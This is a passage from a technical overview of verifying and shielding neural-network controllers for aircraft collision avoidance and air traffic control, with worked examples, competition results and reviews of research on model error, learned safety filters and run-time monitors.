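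Suppose a network with two ReLUs controls the follower in the two-aircraft encounter at a closing speed of 60 knots. Its input is the gap g in nautical miles, and its output u is a deceleration in knots per minute:

a = max(0, 8 − g)

b = max(0, 7 − g)

u = 20a − 20b

The network holds speed at gaps above 8 NM and brakes fully below 7 NM. In between, it brakes harder as the gap shrinks. The engineer wants to prove that it brakes by at least 10 knots per minute at every gap from 6.5 to 7.5 NM, so any output below 10 is forbidden in that range.

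In this region 8 − g is always positive, so the first unit is always active. The second unit can be in either case, and the tool examines both:

- If it is active, the gap is at most 7 NM and u = 20(8 − g) − 20(7 − g) = 20.
- If it is inactive, the gap is at least 7 NM and u = 20(8 − g). This is lowest at 7.5 NM, where it equals 10.

Neither case allows an output below 10, which proves the property. If the engineer had asked for at least 12 knots per minute, the tool would have returned a counterexample, such as a gap of 7.5 NM.

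With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network of 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It temporarily ignores the link between a unit's weighted sum and its output, solves the remaining linear problem, and repairs the units whose values do not match. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs fail to settle it.

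Other tools calculate bounds on the output. In the example, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and b between 0 and 0.5, so u must lie between 0 and 30. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the lower one combines the lowest a with the highest b, which occur at opposite ends of the region. If the tool splits the region at 7 NM, the same calculation gives 10 to 30 for one part and 10 to 20 for the other, and the proof succeeds.

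A better bound keeps track of how both units depend on the gap. Between 6.5 and 7.5 NM, b is never above the straight line (7.5 − g)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

u ≥ 20(8 − g) − 10(7.5 − g) = 85 − 10g,

which is at least 10 throughout the region, without any splitting. The best current tools calculate linear bounds like this for the whole network. Where the bounds are too loose, they split a unit or the input region and try again, working on many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

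### The networks that current tools can handle

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results. The main track contained 3,373 properties, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them within the time limits. The table shows some of its results.

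| Network | Parameters | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
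| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. Across such a small input region, most ReLUs stay either active or inactive. The transformer properties let every pixel change slightly, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

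Controllers are usually far smaller than image classifiers, so they are good candidates for verification. But a network that directs many aircraft has many inputs, and the properties to be verified must cover wide ranges of those inputs. Splitting each input's range in half divides the input space into 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, and into about a trillion for a network with 40 inputs, such as four quantities for each of ten aircraft.

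A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample; α,β-CROWN returned one. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But ACT made ten errors on other networks, and a false proof on the transformer test would probably have gone unnoticed because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers aim to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

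The second-place tool, vibecheck, had no errors in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, which suggests that writing a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist work.

### ACAS X and the networks that compress it

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-known test of these methods. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, models an encounter as a Markov decision process. The states describe the relative motion of two aircraft, the actions are the advisories the system can issue, and the penalties are for collisions and unnecessary alerts. Engineers solve this problem by dynamic programming, the same kind of backward calculation that produces a probabilistic shield, and get a table of the expected penalty for every advisory in every state.

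These tables are very large. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) trained neural networks to approximate them, which cut storage by a factor of 1,000 and allowed the system to run on existing avionics. The training penalised errors unequally so that the networks would rank the advisories in the same order as the table even where their cost estimates were slightly off. In simulated encounters, the networks improved both safety and efficiency.

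The networks that researchers usually verify come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. The system can advise a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

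Katz, Barrett and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never report it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. The usual test set has ten properties, of which four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, making 186 problems. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

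Of these properties, 139 are true and 47 are false. A false property means that for at least one input the network does not behave as its designers intended, but this does not necessarily cause a collision.

The networks are still a research prototype. RTCA, the US organisation that develops avionics standards, published standards for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. Both standardised versions look up their advisories in tables, and most airliners still carry TCAS.

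### Why correct advisories can still end in a collision

One of the ten properties requires the network to advise a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property by advising left and right turns in alternate seconds, but the aircraft would then fly almost straight into the intruder. Proofs about single outputs are called open-loop. Showing that a whole encounter is safe requires a closed-loop proof, which also covers how the aircraft moves after each advisory and which advisory the network gives next.

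Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flew straight. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

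Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left finitely many possible inputs, so a program could run the networks on each one instead of reasoning about their units. The program divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each. It calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this until no states were left or it reached a distance of 10 NM, where encounters begin.

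The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back.

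Another collision followed a switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. At the time of the switch, the intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, where the bearing input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but a network treats them as opposite ends of a range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

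Many of these cases would have been hard to find by simulation. On average, 17 out of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude ended in a near mid-air collision, compared with 0.07 when the aircraft started at different altitudes. Across 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the protected aircraft was never faster than 268 knots in a collision, but the backward search found a case at 522 knots.

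These results are compatible with the finding that the networks improve safety on average. The usual measure compares the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents many collisions can score well even if it causes a few new ones. A designer who wants an absolute guarantee cannot accept any new collisions.

The proof succeeded for the rounded system when the protected aircraft flew at roughly 590 to 710 knots. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and there was a counterexample at 571 knots. The program checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 600 knots, cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about half a second, so a complete proof would have to cover the time between checks. Bak and Tran explain that existing methods could do this by enlarging the sets of states.

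The guarantee does not carry over to the original networks, but engineers could build the rounding into the real system. The system would then behave like a large lookup table without having to store one.

### Following the network and the aircraft together

Reachability tools also work forwards from a set of possible states. They bound the network's outputs over that set, use the dynamics model to calculate a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat these steps from the new set. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applies this approach to ACAS Xu over a limited time. If none of the sets contains a collision, every encounter that begins in the initial set is safe for that time.

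The sets have to be slightly too large at each step, because the tool uses bounds instead of exact values, and the excess accumulates. If each step made the set 10 per cent wider than it should be, it would be about 300 times too wide after 60 steps and would almost certainly include a collision. Starting from smaller sets reduces the excess but requires many more calculations. An earlier analysis of a simplified system, with smaller networks and fixed speeds, divided the states into 74 million pieces and took 227 processor hours. Unlike Bak and Tran's study, that analysis could allow for sensor errors and delayed pilot responses.

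Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that in practice these methods give useful guarantees for at most a few seconds, while a flight lasts hours. Combining copies of the network, one per time step, into one large verification problem avoids some of the excess, but for an ACAS Xu network, ten steps already require 3,000 ReLUs.

### Certificates that need only one step

A barrier function avoids this problem because the system stays safe forever if every step satisfies the barrier condition. The engineer can therefore use a verification tool to check one step of the policy from every state in the safe set.

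At a closing speed of 60 knots and a decay rate of 0.5 per minute, the barrier function from the earlier encounter requires the two-unit network to decelerate by at least 85 − 10g knots per minute. This equals the linear bound calculated above, so the network satisfies the condition from 6.5 to 7.5 NM. At 8 NM, the condition requires a deceleration of 5 knots per minute, but the network holds its speed. The tool would return this as a counterexample, although the follower still has plenty of room to brake. The barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a failed proof does not show that the network is dangerous. A complete proof would also have to cover every other closing speed.

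When nobody can write down a suitable function, a second neural network can learn one. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained certificates for a spacecraft that has to dock without exceeding a speed limit. A Lyapunov function shows that a system reaches its goal, and their certificate V combines this with a barrier function. For a policy π and dynamics f, it must satisfy three conditions:

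V(x) ≤ β in every starting state

V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε in every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β

V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state, where α > β and ε > 0

Here a high value of V means danger. V starts at or below β and falls by at least ε with each step, so it can never rise to α. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever, and the system must eventually reach the goal. If β is 1, V is never negative and ε is 0.01, this takes at most 100 steps.

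Training makes the conditions hold at sampled states, and a verification tool then checks them everywhere. If the tool finds a counterexample, developers can add it to the training data and retrain. The check is essential because trained certificates can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN refuted six of the 12 safety certificates, although the set deliberately included some that had not yet been fine-tuned.

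Mandal and colleagues made training and checking easier by fixing V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the third condition holds automatically. They also divided large problems among several certificates, each of which proves that the spacecraft safely reaches the region the next one covers.

Verification still limits what the policy can look like. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, by Mandal, Amir and colleagues, describes how the group changed the docking problem for another proof. They reduced the policy's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 20 and replaced smooth units with ReLUs. They started the spacecraft at most 5 metres from its target instead of 150. Because verification tools work best with straight lines, they replaced the round docking area with a square and approximated total speed by measuring it along 400 directions.

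With these changes, k-induction could prove that the spacecraft reaches its target. This method considers k consecutive steps from any state and requires the distance to the target to fall over the whole sequence, but not at every step. Several methods based on reachable sets failed on the same problem. The certificates proved that a controller was safe, but a spacecraft moving slowly in two dimensions has only four state variables, fewer than two aircraft that can turn and change speed.

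### Learned filters that an engineer can check

A verification tool can also check a filter instead of the policy. The network then learns only to correct unsafe actions, and the policy can be any size. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu et al., 2026) gives such a filter the same structure as a predictive safety filter. The learned filter solves a quadratic program, but RL chooses the constraint values that normally come from a dynamics model. During training, the filter runs only about ten solver iterations, which makes it fast.

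This structure makes a proof possible because the best solution of a quadratic program satisfies a known set of equations and inequalities. The engineer can include these in a single optimisation problem over all safe states and all actions a policy might propose. If even the worst combination leads to a next state inside the safe set, the filter keeps the system safe for ever.

The filter that Yin and colleagues call model-free is trained without a model, but the proof applies to linear systems and needs the system's exact equations of motion. The proof also assumes that the solver runs until it finds the best solution, so it does not cover a filter that stops after ten iterations. It relies on a non-convex optimisation problem, which is hard to solve for large systems. In simulations, the filter was safer and intervened less than both a conventional predictive filter and an ordinary neural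 network.

### Dividing the proof with a theorem prover

Mitsch proposes splitting a closed-loop proof into two parts. First, an engineer uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to show that a set of rules is safe. The rules specify which actions a controller may take in each situation, and the proof can use differential equations and cover unlimited time. A verification tool then solves an open-loop problem by showing that the network always follows the rules.

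In the two-aircraft encounter, holding speed for a minute at a closing speed of c knots uses up c/60 NM, and braking afterwards uses up another c²/2400 NM. A suitable rule is therefore that the follower may hold its speed for the next minute only if the gap is at least

5 + c/60 + c²/2400 NM.

This gives 7.5 NM at 60 knots. The theorem prover would show once that any controller that follows the rule, and otherwise brakes fully, keeps the aircraft 5 NM apart. The verification tool would then only have to show that the network never holds speed at a smaller gap. The c² term makes this limit nonlinear, and most tools accept only linear limits, but Mitsch points to a method that extends them to nonlinear ones. The same rules can also supply part of the training reward, as well as run-time monitors that check whether reality matches the proved model. Mitsch's framework as a whole is still a proposal,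 although many of its parts exist.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried a similar division on a policy trained with RL. In their simplified game, two aircraft fly towards each other and can accelerate only up or down. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft but cannot accelerate as strongly. The policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units.

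They first calculated the critical states, in which the aircraft can still escape but only if it acts correctly now. If the network chooses a safe action in every critical state, it avoids all collisions, so the tool does not have to examine the other states. This left 185,000 small cubes to check, out of the 23.2 million into which they had divided the states.

The tool proved the network safe in only 21,400 of these cubes, or 12 per cent, and found a counterexample in over 90 per cent of the rest. Some counterexamples may be harmless because the calculation rounded the limits cautiously. In a random sample, 9.9 per cent of encounters entered a critical cube. Training therefore gave the network little experience of the states where its decisions mattered most, and ordinary tests would seldom have revealed its mistakes.

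### Shielding only where the proof fails

Proving a network safe in most states is still useful if a shield can protect the system in the rest. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two robot navigation tasks and examined the best five for each. On the simpler task, none of the five had a collision in 100 trials, but a verification tool found inputs that would make each of them hit a wall. In a further test, their collision rates were between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent, too low for 100 trials to detect reliably.

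A conventional shield prevented all these collisions, but it had to check every decision, which made the system 31 to 40 times slower. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore developed a method that switches the shield on only where it may be needed:

1. A program repeatedly divides the input space and tests random samples to estimate which regions are safe.
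2. A verification tool checks each region that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. Another program groups the unsafe regions and describes them with a compact formula.
4. During operation, the system evaluates this formula at every step and calls the shield only if the current input is in an unsafe region.

The sampling in the first step saves time without weakening the guarantee, because the policy acts alone only in regions that the verification tool has proved safe. In the two-aircraft encounter, the two-unit network satisfies the barrier condition at 60 knots from 6.5 to 7.5 NM and above 8.5 NM, where the condition allows it to hold speed. A barrier filter would therefore need to run only between 7.5 and 8.5 NM.

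The computing time saved depends on how often the system enters the unsafe regions. If a step with the shield takes 35 times as long as one without, and the shield runs in 10 per cent of steps, the average step takes 4.4 times as long. For Genin and colleagues' network, the shield would have to cover nearly all the critical states, but most encounters would never use it. Steps that run the shield still take as long as before, so a controller with a fixed deadline for every decision needs a computer fast enough to run it. The method therefore mainly saves energy and leaves processing time for other tasks.

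## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong

Every proof about a safeguard depends on its dynamics model. If a real aircraft does something the model rules out, the proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer guarantees that the aircraft is safe.

In the encounter between two aircraft, suppose again that the follower can slow by only 15 knots per minute, not the 20 assumed in the model. The follower starts 6.5 NM behind the leader, closing at 60 knots. This state is on the edge of the model's safe set, so the follower brakes as hard as it can.

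| Minutes of full braking | Closing speed in the model (knots) | Gap in the model (NM) | Real closing speed (knots) | Real gap (NM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6.50 | 60 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 40 | 5.67 | 45 | 5.63 |
| 2 | 20 | 5.17 | 30 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.00 | 15 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 4.50 |

The follower loses separation after two minutes. Checking the state again every minute doesn't help. After the first minute, the closing speed is 45 knots and the real gap is already smaller than the 5.84 NM required by the model at that speed. But by then the filter is commanding full braking, which is the strongest command it can give.

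Braking at a knots per minute from a closing speed of c knots uses up c²/(120a) NM. A designer who assumes 15 knots per minute therefore sets the limit at 5 + c²/1800 NM, which is 7 NM at 60 knots and 13 NM at 120 knots, up from 6.5 and 11 NM. This robustness requires extra spacing in every encounter. If the follower can actually slow by 20 knots per minute, full braking from 7 NM at a closing speed of 60 knots leaves it 5.5 NM behind the leader, 0.5 NM more than the rules require.

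### Where the errors come from

Weak braking is an error in the dynamics. The model can also be wrong about what the sensors measure, how quickly the crew responds, what the wind does and how other aircraft behave. The next table shows how an invented but plausible error of each kind moves the limit when the measured closing speed is 60 knots.

| Source of error | Example | Limit (NM) |
|---|---|---|
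| None | | 6.50 |
| Dynamics | The follower slows by 15 knots per minute instead of 20 | 7.00 |
| Sensing | The true gap is 0.1 NM smaller than measured and the closing speed 5 knots higher | 6.86 |
| Delay | The follower starts braking 30 seconds late | 7.00 |
| Wind | The follower suddenly gains 10 knots more tailwind than the leader | 7.04 |
| Other aircraft | The leader slows by up to 10 knots per minute | 8.00 |

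A wind that pushes both aircraft equally changes neither the gap nor the closing speed, so only the difference between them matters.

If all five errors occurred together, the limit would need to be 16.4 NM, more than three times the legal minimum. Adding up the five separate increases gives only 9.9 NM. The closing speed would start at 75 knots and reach 80 by the time the follower began to brake. With weak brakes and a slowing leader, it would then fall by only 5 knots per minute, so braking alone would use up 10.7 NM.

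Most of this comes from an implausible case in which the leader keeps slowing for over 15 minutes and loses 165 knots. If the designer can also assume that the leader loses at most 20 knots in total, the limit falls to 10.6 NM. Describing more carefully what can go wrong may therefore save more airspace than improving the aircraft would.

### Worst-case bounds

The robust limits above replace the assumption that the model is exact with the assumption that its error never exceeds a stated bound. For a linear model, Schoellig and colleagues show how to turn such an error into a disturbance. If the true system is x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k and the engineer has only estimates Â and B̂, then

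x_{k+1} = Âx_k + B̂u_k + w̃_k, where w̃_k = (A − Â)x_k + (B − B̂)u_k + w_k.

The new disturbance w̃ is the original disturbance plus the effect of errors in the estimates of A and B. If the states, the actions and these errors are bounded, w̃ is bounded too, and methods designed for wind or hostile pilots can handle it. In the encounter, brakes that fall short by up to 5 knots per minute have the same effect as a leader that slows by up to 5 knots per minute.

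As described earlier, reachability analysis treats the disturbance as an opponent, and predictive filters tighten their constraints. A robust barrier function must satisfy its condition for the worst disturbance. For example, if the follower may achieve as little as three quarters of any deceleration the filter commands, the filter must command 15 knots per minute instead of 10 at a gap of 7.5 NM and a closing speed of 60 knots, with a decay rate of 0.5 per minute.

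The proof assumes that the bound on model error is correct. An engineer can take the bound from an aircraft's performance data or from the largest error recorded so far, as the builders of the wheeled loader's filter did. Either way, the next aircraft may exceed it. Raising the bound makes this less likely but uses more airspace in every encounter, and Schoellig and colleagues find that worst-case bounds derived from learned models are often too conservative in practice.

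### Learned models with error bounds

An engineer can set the bound from data instead of choosing one for all situations. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result of an action as a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and large far from it. Suppose the model predicts from past flights that the follower can slow by 17 knots per minute, with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer who subtracts three standard deviations assumes 14 knots per minute and sets the limit at 7.14 NM. If more flights reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, the limit falls to 6.86 NM.

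Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a simulated car that crosses hilly ground under a speed limit. Their Gaussian process had no measurements from one stretch of the terrain. When the controller ignored the uncertainty, the car broke the limit. Keeping the predicted speed two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations but made the drive less efficient. Once the model had measurements from that stretch, the car stayed within the limit and recovered some of the lost performance.

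In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) builds a filter from such a model. It resembles model predictive shielding, but predicts a region for each future step instead of a single state:

1. The Gaussian process predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the next state if the policy's action goes ahead.
2. It then predicts an ellipsoid for each further step under a fallback controller.
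3. The filter accepts the action if all the ellipsoids avoid the failure set and the last one lies inside the fallback's terminal set. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

The size of the ellipsoids depends on the risk permitted at each step, and these risks add up. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the permitted risk was 1 in 10,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the total is at most 10 per cent, so the theorem guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of a safe episode.

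Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids much simulation. To show by sampling, with 99 per cent confidence, that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, the filter would need about 46,000 simulated continuations without a failure for every decision. For a cart balancing a pole, Goodall found that a 100-step prediction took 6.5 seconds with ellipsoids and 116 seconds with only 5,000 samples. That is still far too slow for a real cart, though 6.5 seconds might be fast enough for air traffic control.

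At the end of training, the filter had a perfect safety record on all ten test tasks, averaged over five training runs. Two constrained RL algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, violated safety constraints on most of the tasks, although they were given less information at the start. But the filter's caution sometimes reduced reward sharply. When the cart had to travel at a set speed while balancing the pole, the filtered policy scored 31 on average, compared with 65 for a filter that had the exact model and 171 for PPO-Lagrangian, which was safe only 81 per cent of the time. The hopping robot earned the full 1,000 points for not falling, but the fallback took over at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

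The theorem replaces the exact model with several other assumptions. Someone must supply the fallback controller and its terminal set, which normally requires a model of at least part of the system. For the hopping robot, Goodall derived the fallback from the simulator's equations. The true dynamics must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in state or action has a limited effect.

The Gaussian process must also be calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty. It was not calibrated early in training, and the filter let some violations through. Calibration depends partly on the kernel, a formula for how strongly the results of similar actions should resemble each other. In another example from Schoellig and colleagues, a Gaussian process with badly chosen kernel settings made wrong predictions with low uncertainty for terrain where it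 had no measurements. A designer who relied on its error bounds would have set too small a margin there.

Finally, the predictions must stay close to a normal distribution over many steps. Goodall tested this with 5,000 samples per step and considers the deviations mostly negligible. But for one obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions failed the tests at 13 of 21 steps, including all of the last nine. These failures may not matter, since a test with 5,000 samples can detect very small deviations. However, the tests measure the overall shape of the distribution, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on its extreme tails.

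Air traffic poses two further problems. Goodall warns that the calculations may become too demanding above about 20 state variables, and a model of ten aircraft needs about twice as many. The method also requires knowledge of how moving obstacles will behave, and these include every other aircraft.

### Avoiding states where the model is uncertain

A learned model can also mark the region in which it is reliable, and a filter can keep the system inside that region. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), describes one such method, Dyna-SAuR, which trains seven neural networks to predict the next state. Their predictions agree where there is plenty of data and tend to differ elsewhere, so the method treats strong disagreement as a sign that the model may be wrong.

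In an earlier example, a network trained on closing speeds up to 100 knots braked too late at 150. Seven such networks would probably extrapolate differently, and their disagreement at 150 knots would reveal the problem. The filter would then prevent the follower from reaching that closing speed, even with 30 NM of clear airspace ahead.

Dyna-SAuR trains its filter with RL, entirely inside the learned model. The filter gains 1 point for each step in which the system neither fails nor enters an uncertain region, and loses 100 points if either happens. Another term rewards it for leaving the policy as many actions as possible. The policy then trains with the filter on, partly in the real environment, and collects new data. Retraining on these data makes the model reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

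Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation. A cart had to travel almost to the end of its track without dropping its pole, and a two-legged robot with 17 state variables had to walk without falling or jumping too high. With the cart, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten runs. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. It scored higher than PPO-Lagrangian with the cart and about the same with the walking robot, whose performance soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the reliable region is hard to enlarge efficiently when there are so many variables.

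These counts leave out failures during the initial data collection. The filter cannot work until the model has enough experience to be accurate somewhere. This took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot, 100 times as many as the robot takes in each later round of training. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without any safety constraints and replaced every second action with a random one, so the method does not make learning safe from the first step. They gave the competing methods the same amount of experience before counting failures, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

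Recorded data could replace this unsafe phase. There are years of radar tracks for air traffic, but controllers rarely order unusual manoeuvres or let aircraft get close to each other. A filter trained on those records might have to treat emergency braking as uncertain and block it when it was needed.

Dyna-SAuR assumes that the networks' predictions differ wherever they are wrong. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the cart on two slices through the state space, using the first five models from one training run. Every prediction the method treated as reliable was accurate to within 0.01, and the threshold was conservative enough to exclude many other accurate predictions. But the check covered only single-step predictions, and small errors can accumulate. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If all the recorded flights took place in calm weather and the state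 does not include the wind, all seven networks may predict similar braking distances that are wrong in a storm.

### Comparing observed motion with the proved model

A run-time monitor checks whether the model has already failed, rather than predicting where it will fail. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* automatically derives two monitors from a safety proof produced by a theorem prover. The controller monitor checks whether the proved rules allow an action. The model monitor checks whether what happened after the last action is consistent with the equations of motion.

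For the encounter, the model monitor uses the closing speed v and gap g from before an interval of t minutes, and the new values v′ and g′ from after it. With speeds in knots, it checks whether some deceleration a that the model allows satisfies

v′ = v − at and g′ = g − (vt − at²/2)/60.

After one minute of full braking from 6.5 NM, the radar shows a closing speed of 45 knots and a gap of 5.63 NM, which fits a deceleration of 15 knots per minute. If the model allows only 20 knots per minute at full braking, the monitor raises an alarm. If a robust model allows anything from 15 to 20 knots per minute, this deceleration is within its range, and the guarantee holds because the filter would have started braking at 7 NM instead of 6.5 NM.

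When the alarm comes, the follower has one minute left before it loses separation. Descending 1,000 feet at 1,000 feet per minute would take that whole minute, leaving no time to pass the instruction to the crew. A monitor therefore needs a fallback that does not rely on the failed assumption, and enough time to use it. If the monitor detects weak braking during an earlier, harmless manoeuvre, the system can switch to a larger limit. Schoellig and colleagues describe event-triggered learning, in which this kind of alarm triggers a model update.

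Fulton and Platzer respond to an alarm differently. While observations match the model, the policy may choose only actions the controller monitor accepts. After a mismatch, it may choose any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that no longer applies. In one version, the policy then receives rewards for returning the system to states the model describes.

The method was tested with a simulated car that had to follow another. After 100,000 training steps, each policy was run from 12,848 starting states.

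| Simulation | Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random position errors | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random position errors | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

In the lower two rows, the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by 2 units with 5 per cent probability. The monitored policy then crashed from only five starting states, so violating the model's assumptions does not always lead to disaster. But it lost the car in front from 96 per cent of the starting states in both simulations. These experiments used a very simple learning algorithm and give little indication of how well a monitored policy could eventually drive.

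A monitor replaces the assumption that the model is always right with the assumption that it will stay right for the next step. If the leader holds its speed for ten minutes and then brakes sharply, every check passes until the leader brakes. The proof also assumes that the sensors show the complete state. Real measurements contain noise, so the monitor needs some tolerance. Too small a tolerance causes false alarms, while too large a tolerance may cause the monitor to miss a real error.

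### If the model is good enough, why learn at all?

All these remedies require a lot of knowledge about the system. One objection is that engineers who trust a model enough to prove safety could use it to calculate the best controller directly, without RL.

Fulton and Platzer reply that a safety proof usually allows many actions and does not show which is most efficient. A car that always increased its distance from the car ahead would satisfy the rules they proved for the following car. In the encounter, a follower 10 NM behind the leader may hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. The best choice may depend on its schedule, its fuel and the traffic an hour ahead, none of which appears in the safety model.

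A safety model can therefore be much coarser than a performance model. Keeping the aircraft 5 NM apart requires knowing only that the follower can slow by at least 15 knots per minute. Planning an efficient flight would benefit from knowing the actual deceleration, which varies with the aircraft's type, weight and altitude. An error in the performance model wastes time or fuel but leaves the guarantee intact. The policy can thus learn in a detailed but unproven simulator, such as the digital twin of London airspace, while a few conservative inequalities protect the real aircraft. How well its skill transfers from the simulator then affects only efficiency.

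This reply weakens as the safety model becomes more detailed. A coarse model with large margins wastes airspace, and the natural way to reduce the margins is to model the aircraft, wind and crews more accurately. The safety model may eventually be good enough to plan with, and learning then adds little for a small problem. The engineers of ACAS X, for example, calculated their policy directly from a model. With ten aircraft, however, no computer can complete the search even with a perfect model, and a learned policy can still help find good actions quickly.

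## Learned air traffic control agents and how they have performed

Most learned air traffic control agents have worked only in simulators, on simplified versions of a controller's job. The most realistic tests come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Its agents include an RL policy and several that plan by rules or optimisation. None of them has a formal guarantee, and published reports do not show any of them directing real aircraft.

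### Conflict resolution as a learning problem

Two aircraft are in conflict if their predicted paths will bring them too close together. To train an agent to resolve conflicts, a designer chooses what it observes, which instructions it can give and what it is rewarded for. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), Brittain and Wei kept all three simple. Aircraft flew at the same altitude along fixed routes that crossed and merged. Each aircraft had an agent that observed the progress of that aircraft and nearby traffic, and could tell the aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The reward penalized coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft.

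All the agents used the same neural network, which chose one of three actions for one aircraft at a time. A single controller for ten aircraft would have to choose from 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations of actions. Using separate agents makes each choice simpler, but no agent plans for the traffic as a whole. In dense simulated traffic, the agents resolved all conflicts at merging points and 99.97 per cent of those at crossings. At the crossing rate, three in every 10,000 conflicts would still end in a loss of separation.

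Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. Some researchers replaced speed changes with turns, and others combined the two, but most left out climbs and descents, which controllers need to bring aircraft to their cruising levels and down again. Sui and colleagues (2023) included climbs and descents but trained on only two aircraft at a time. Vouros and colleagues (2022) came closer to the real job by using several aircraft and letting agents control heading, level and speed. But their reward penalised only actual losses of separation, so an agent could learn to put off resolving conflicts until the last moment.

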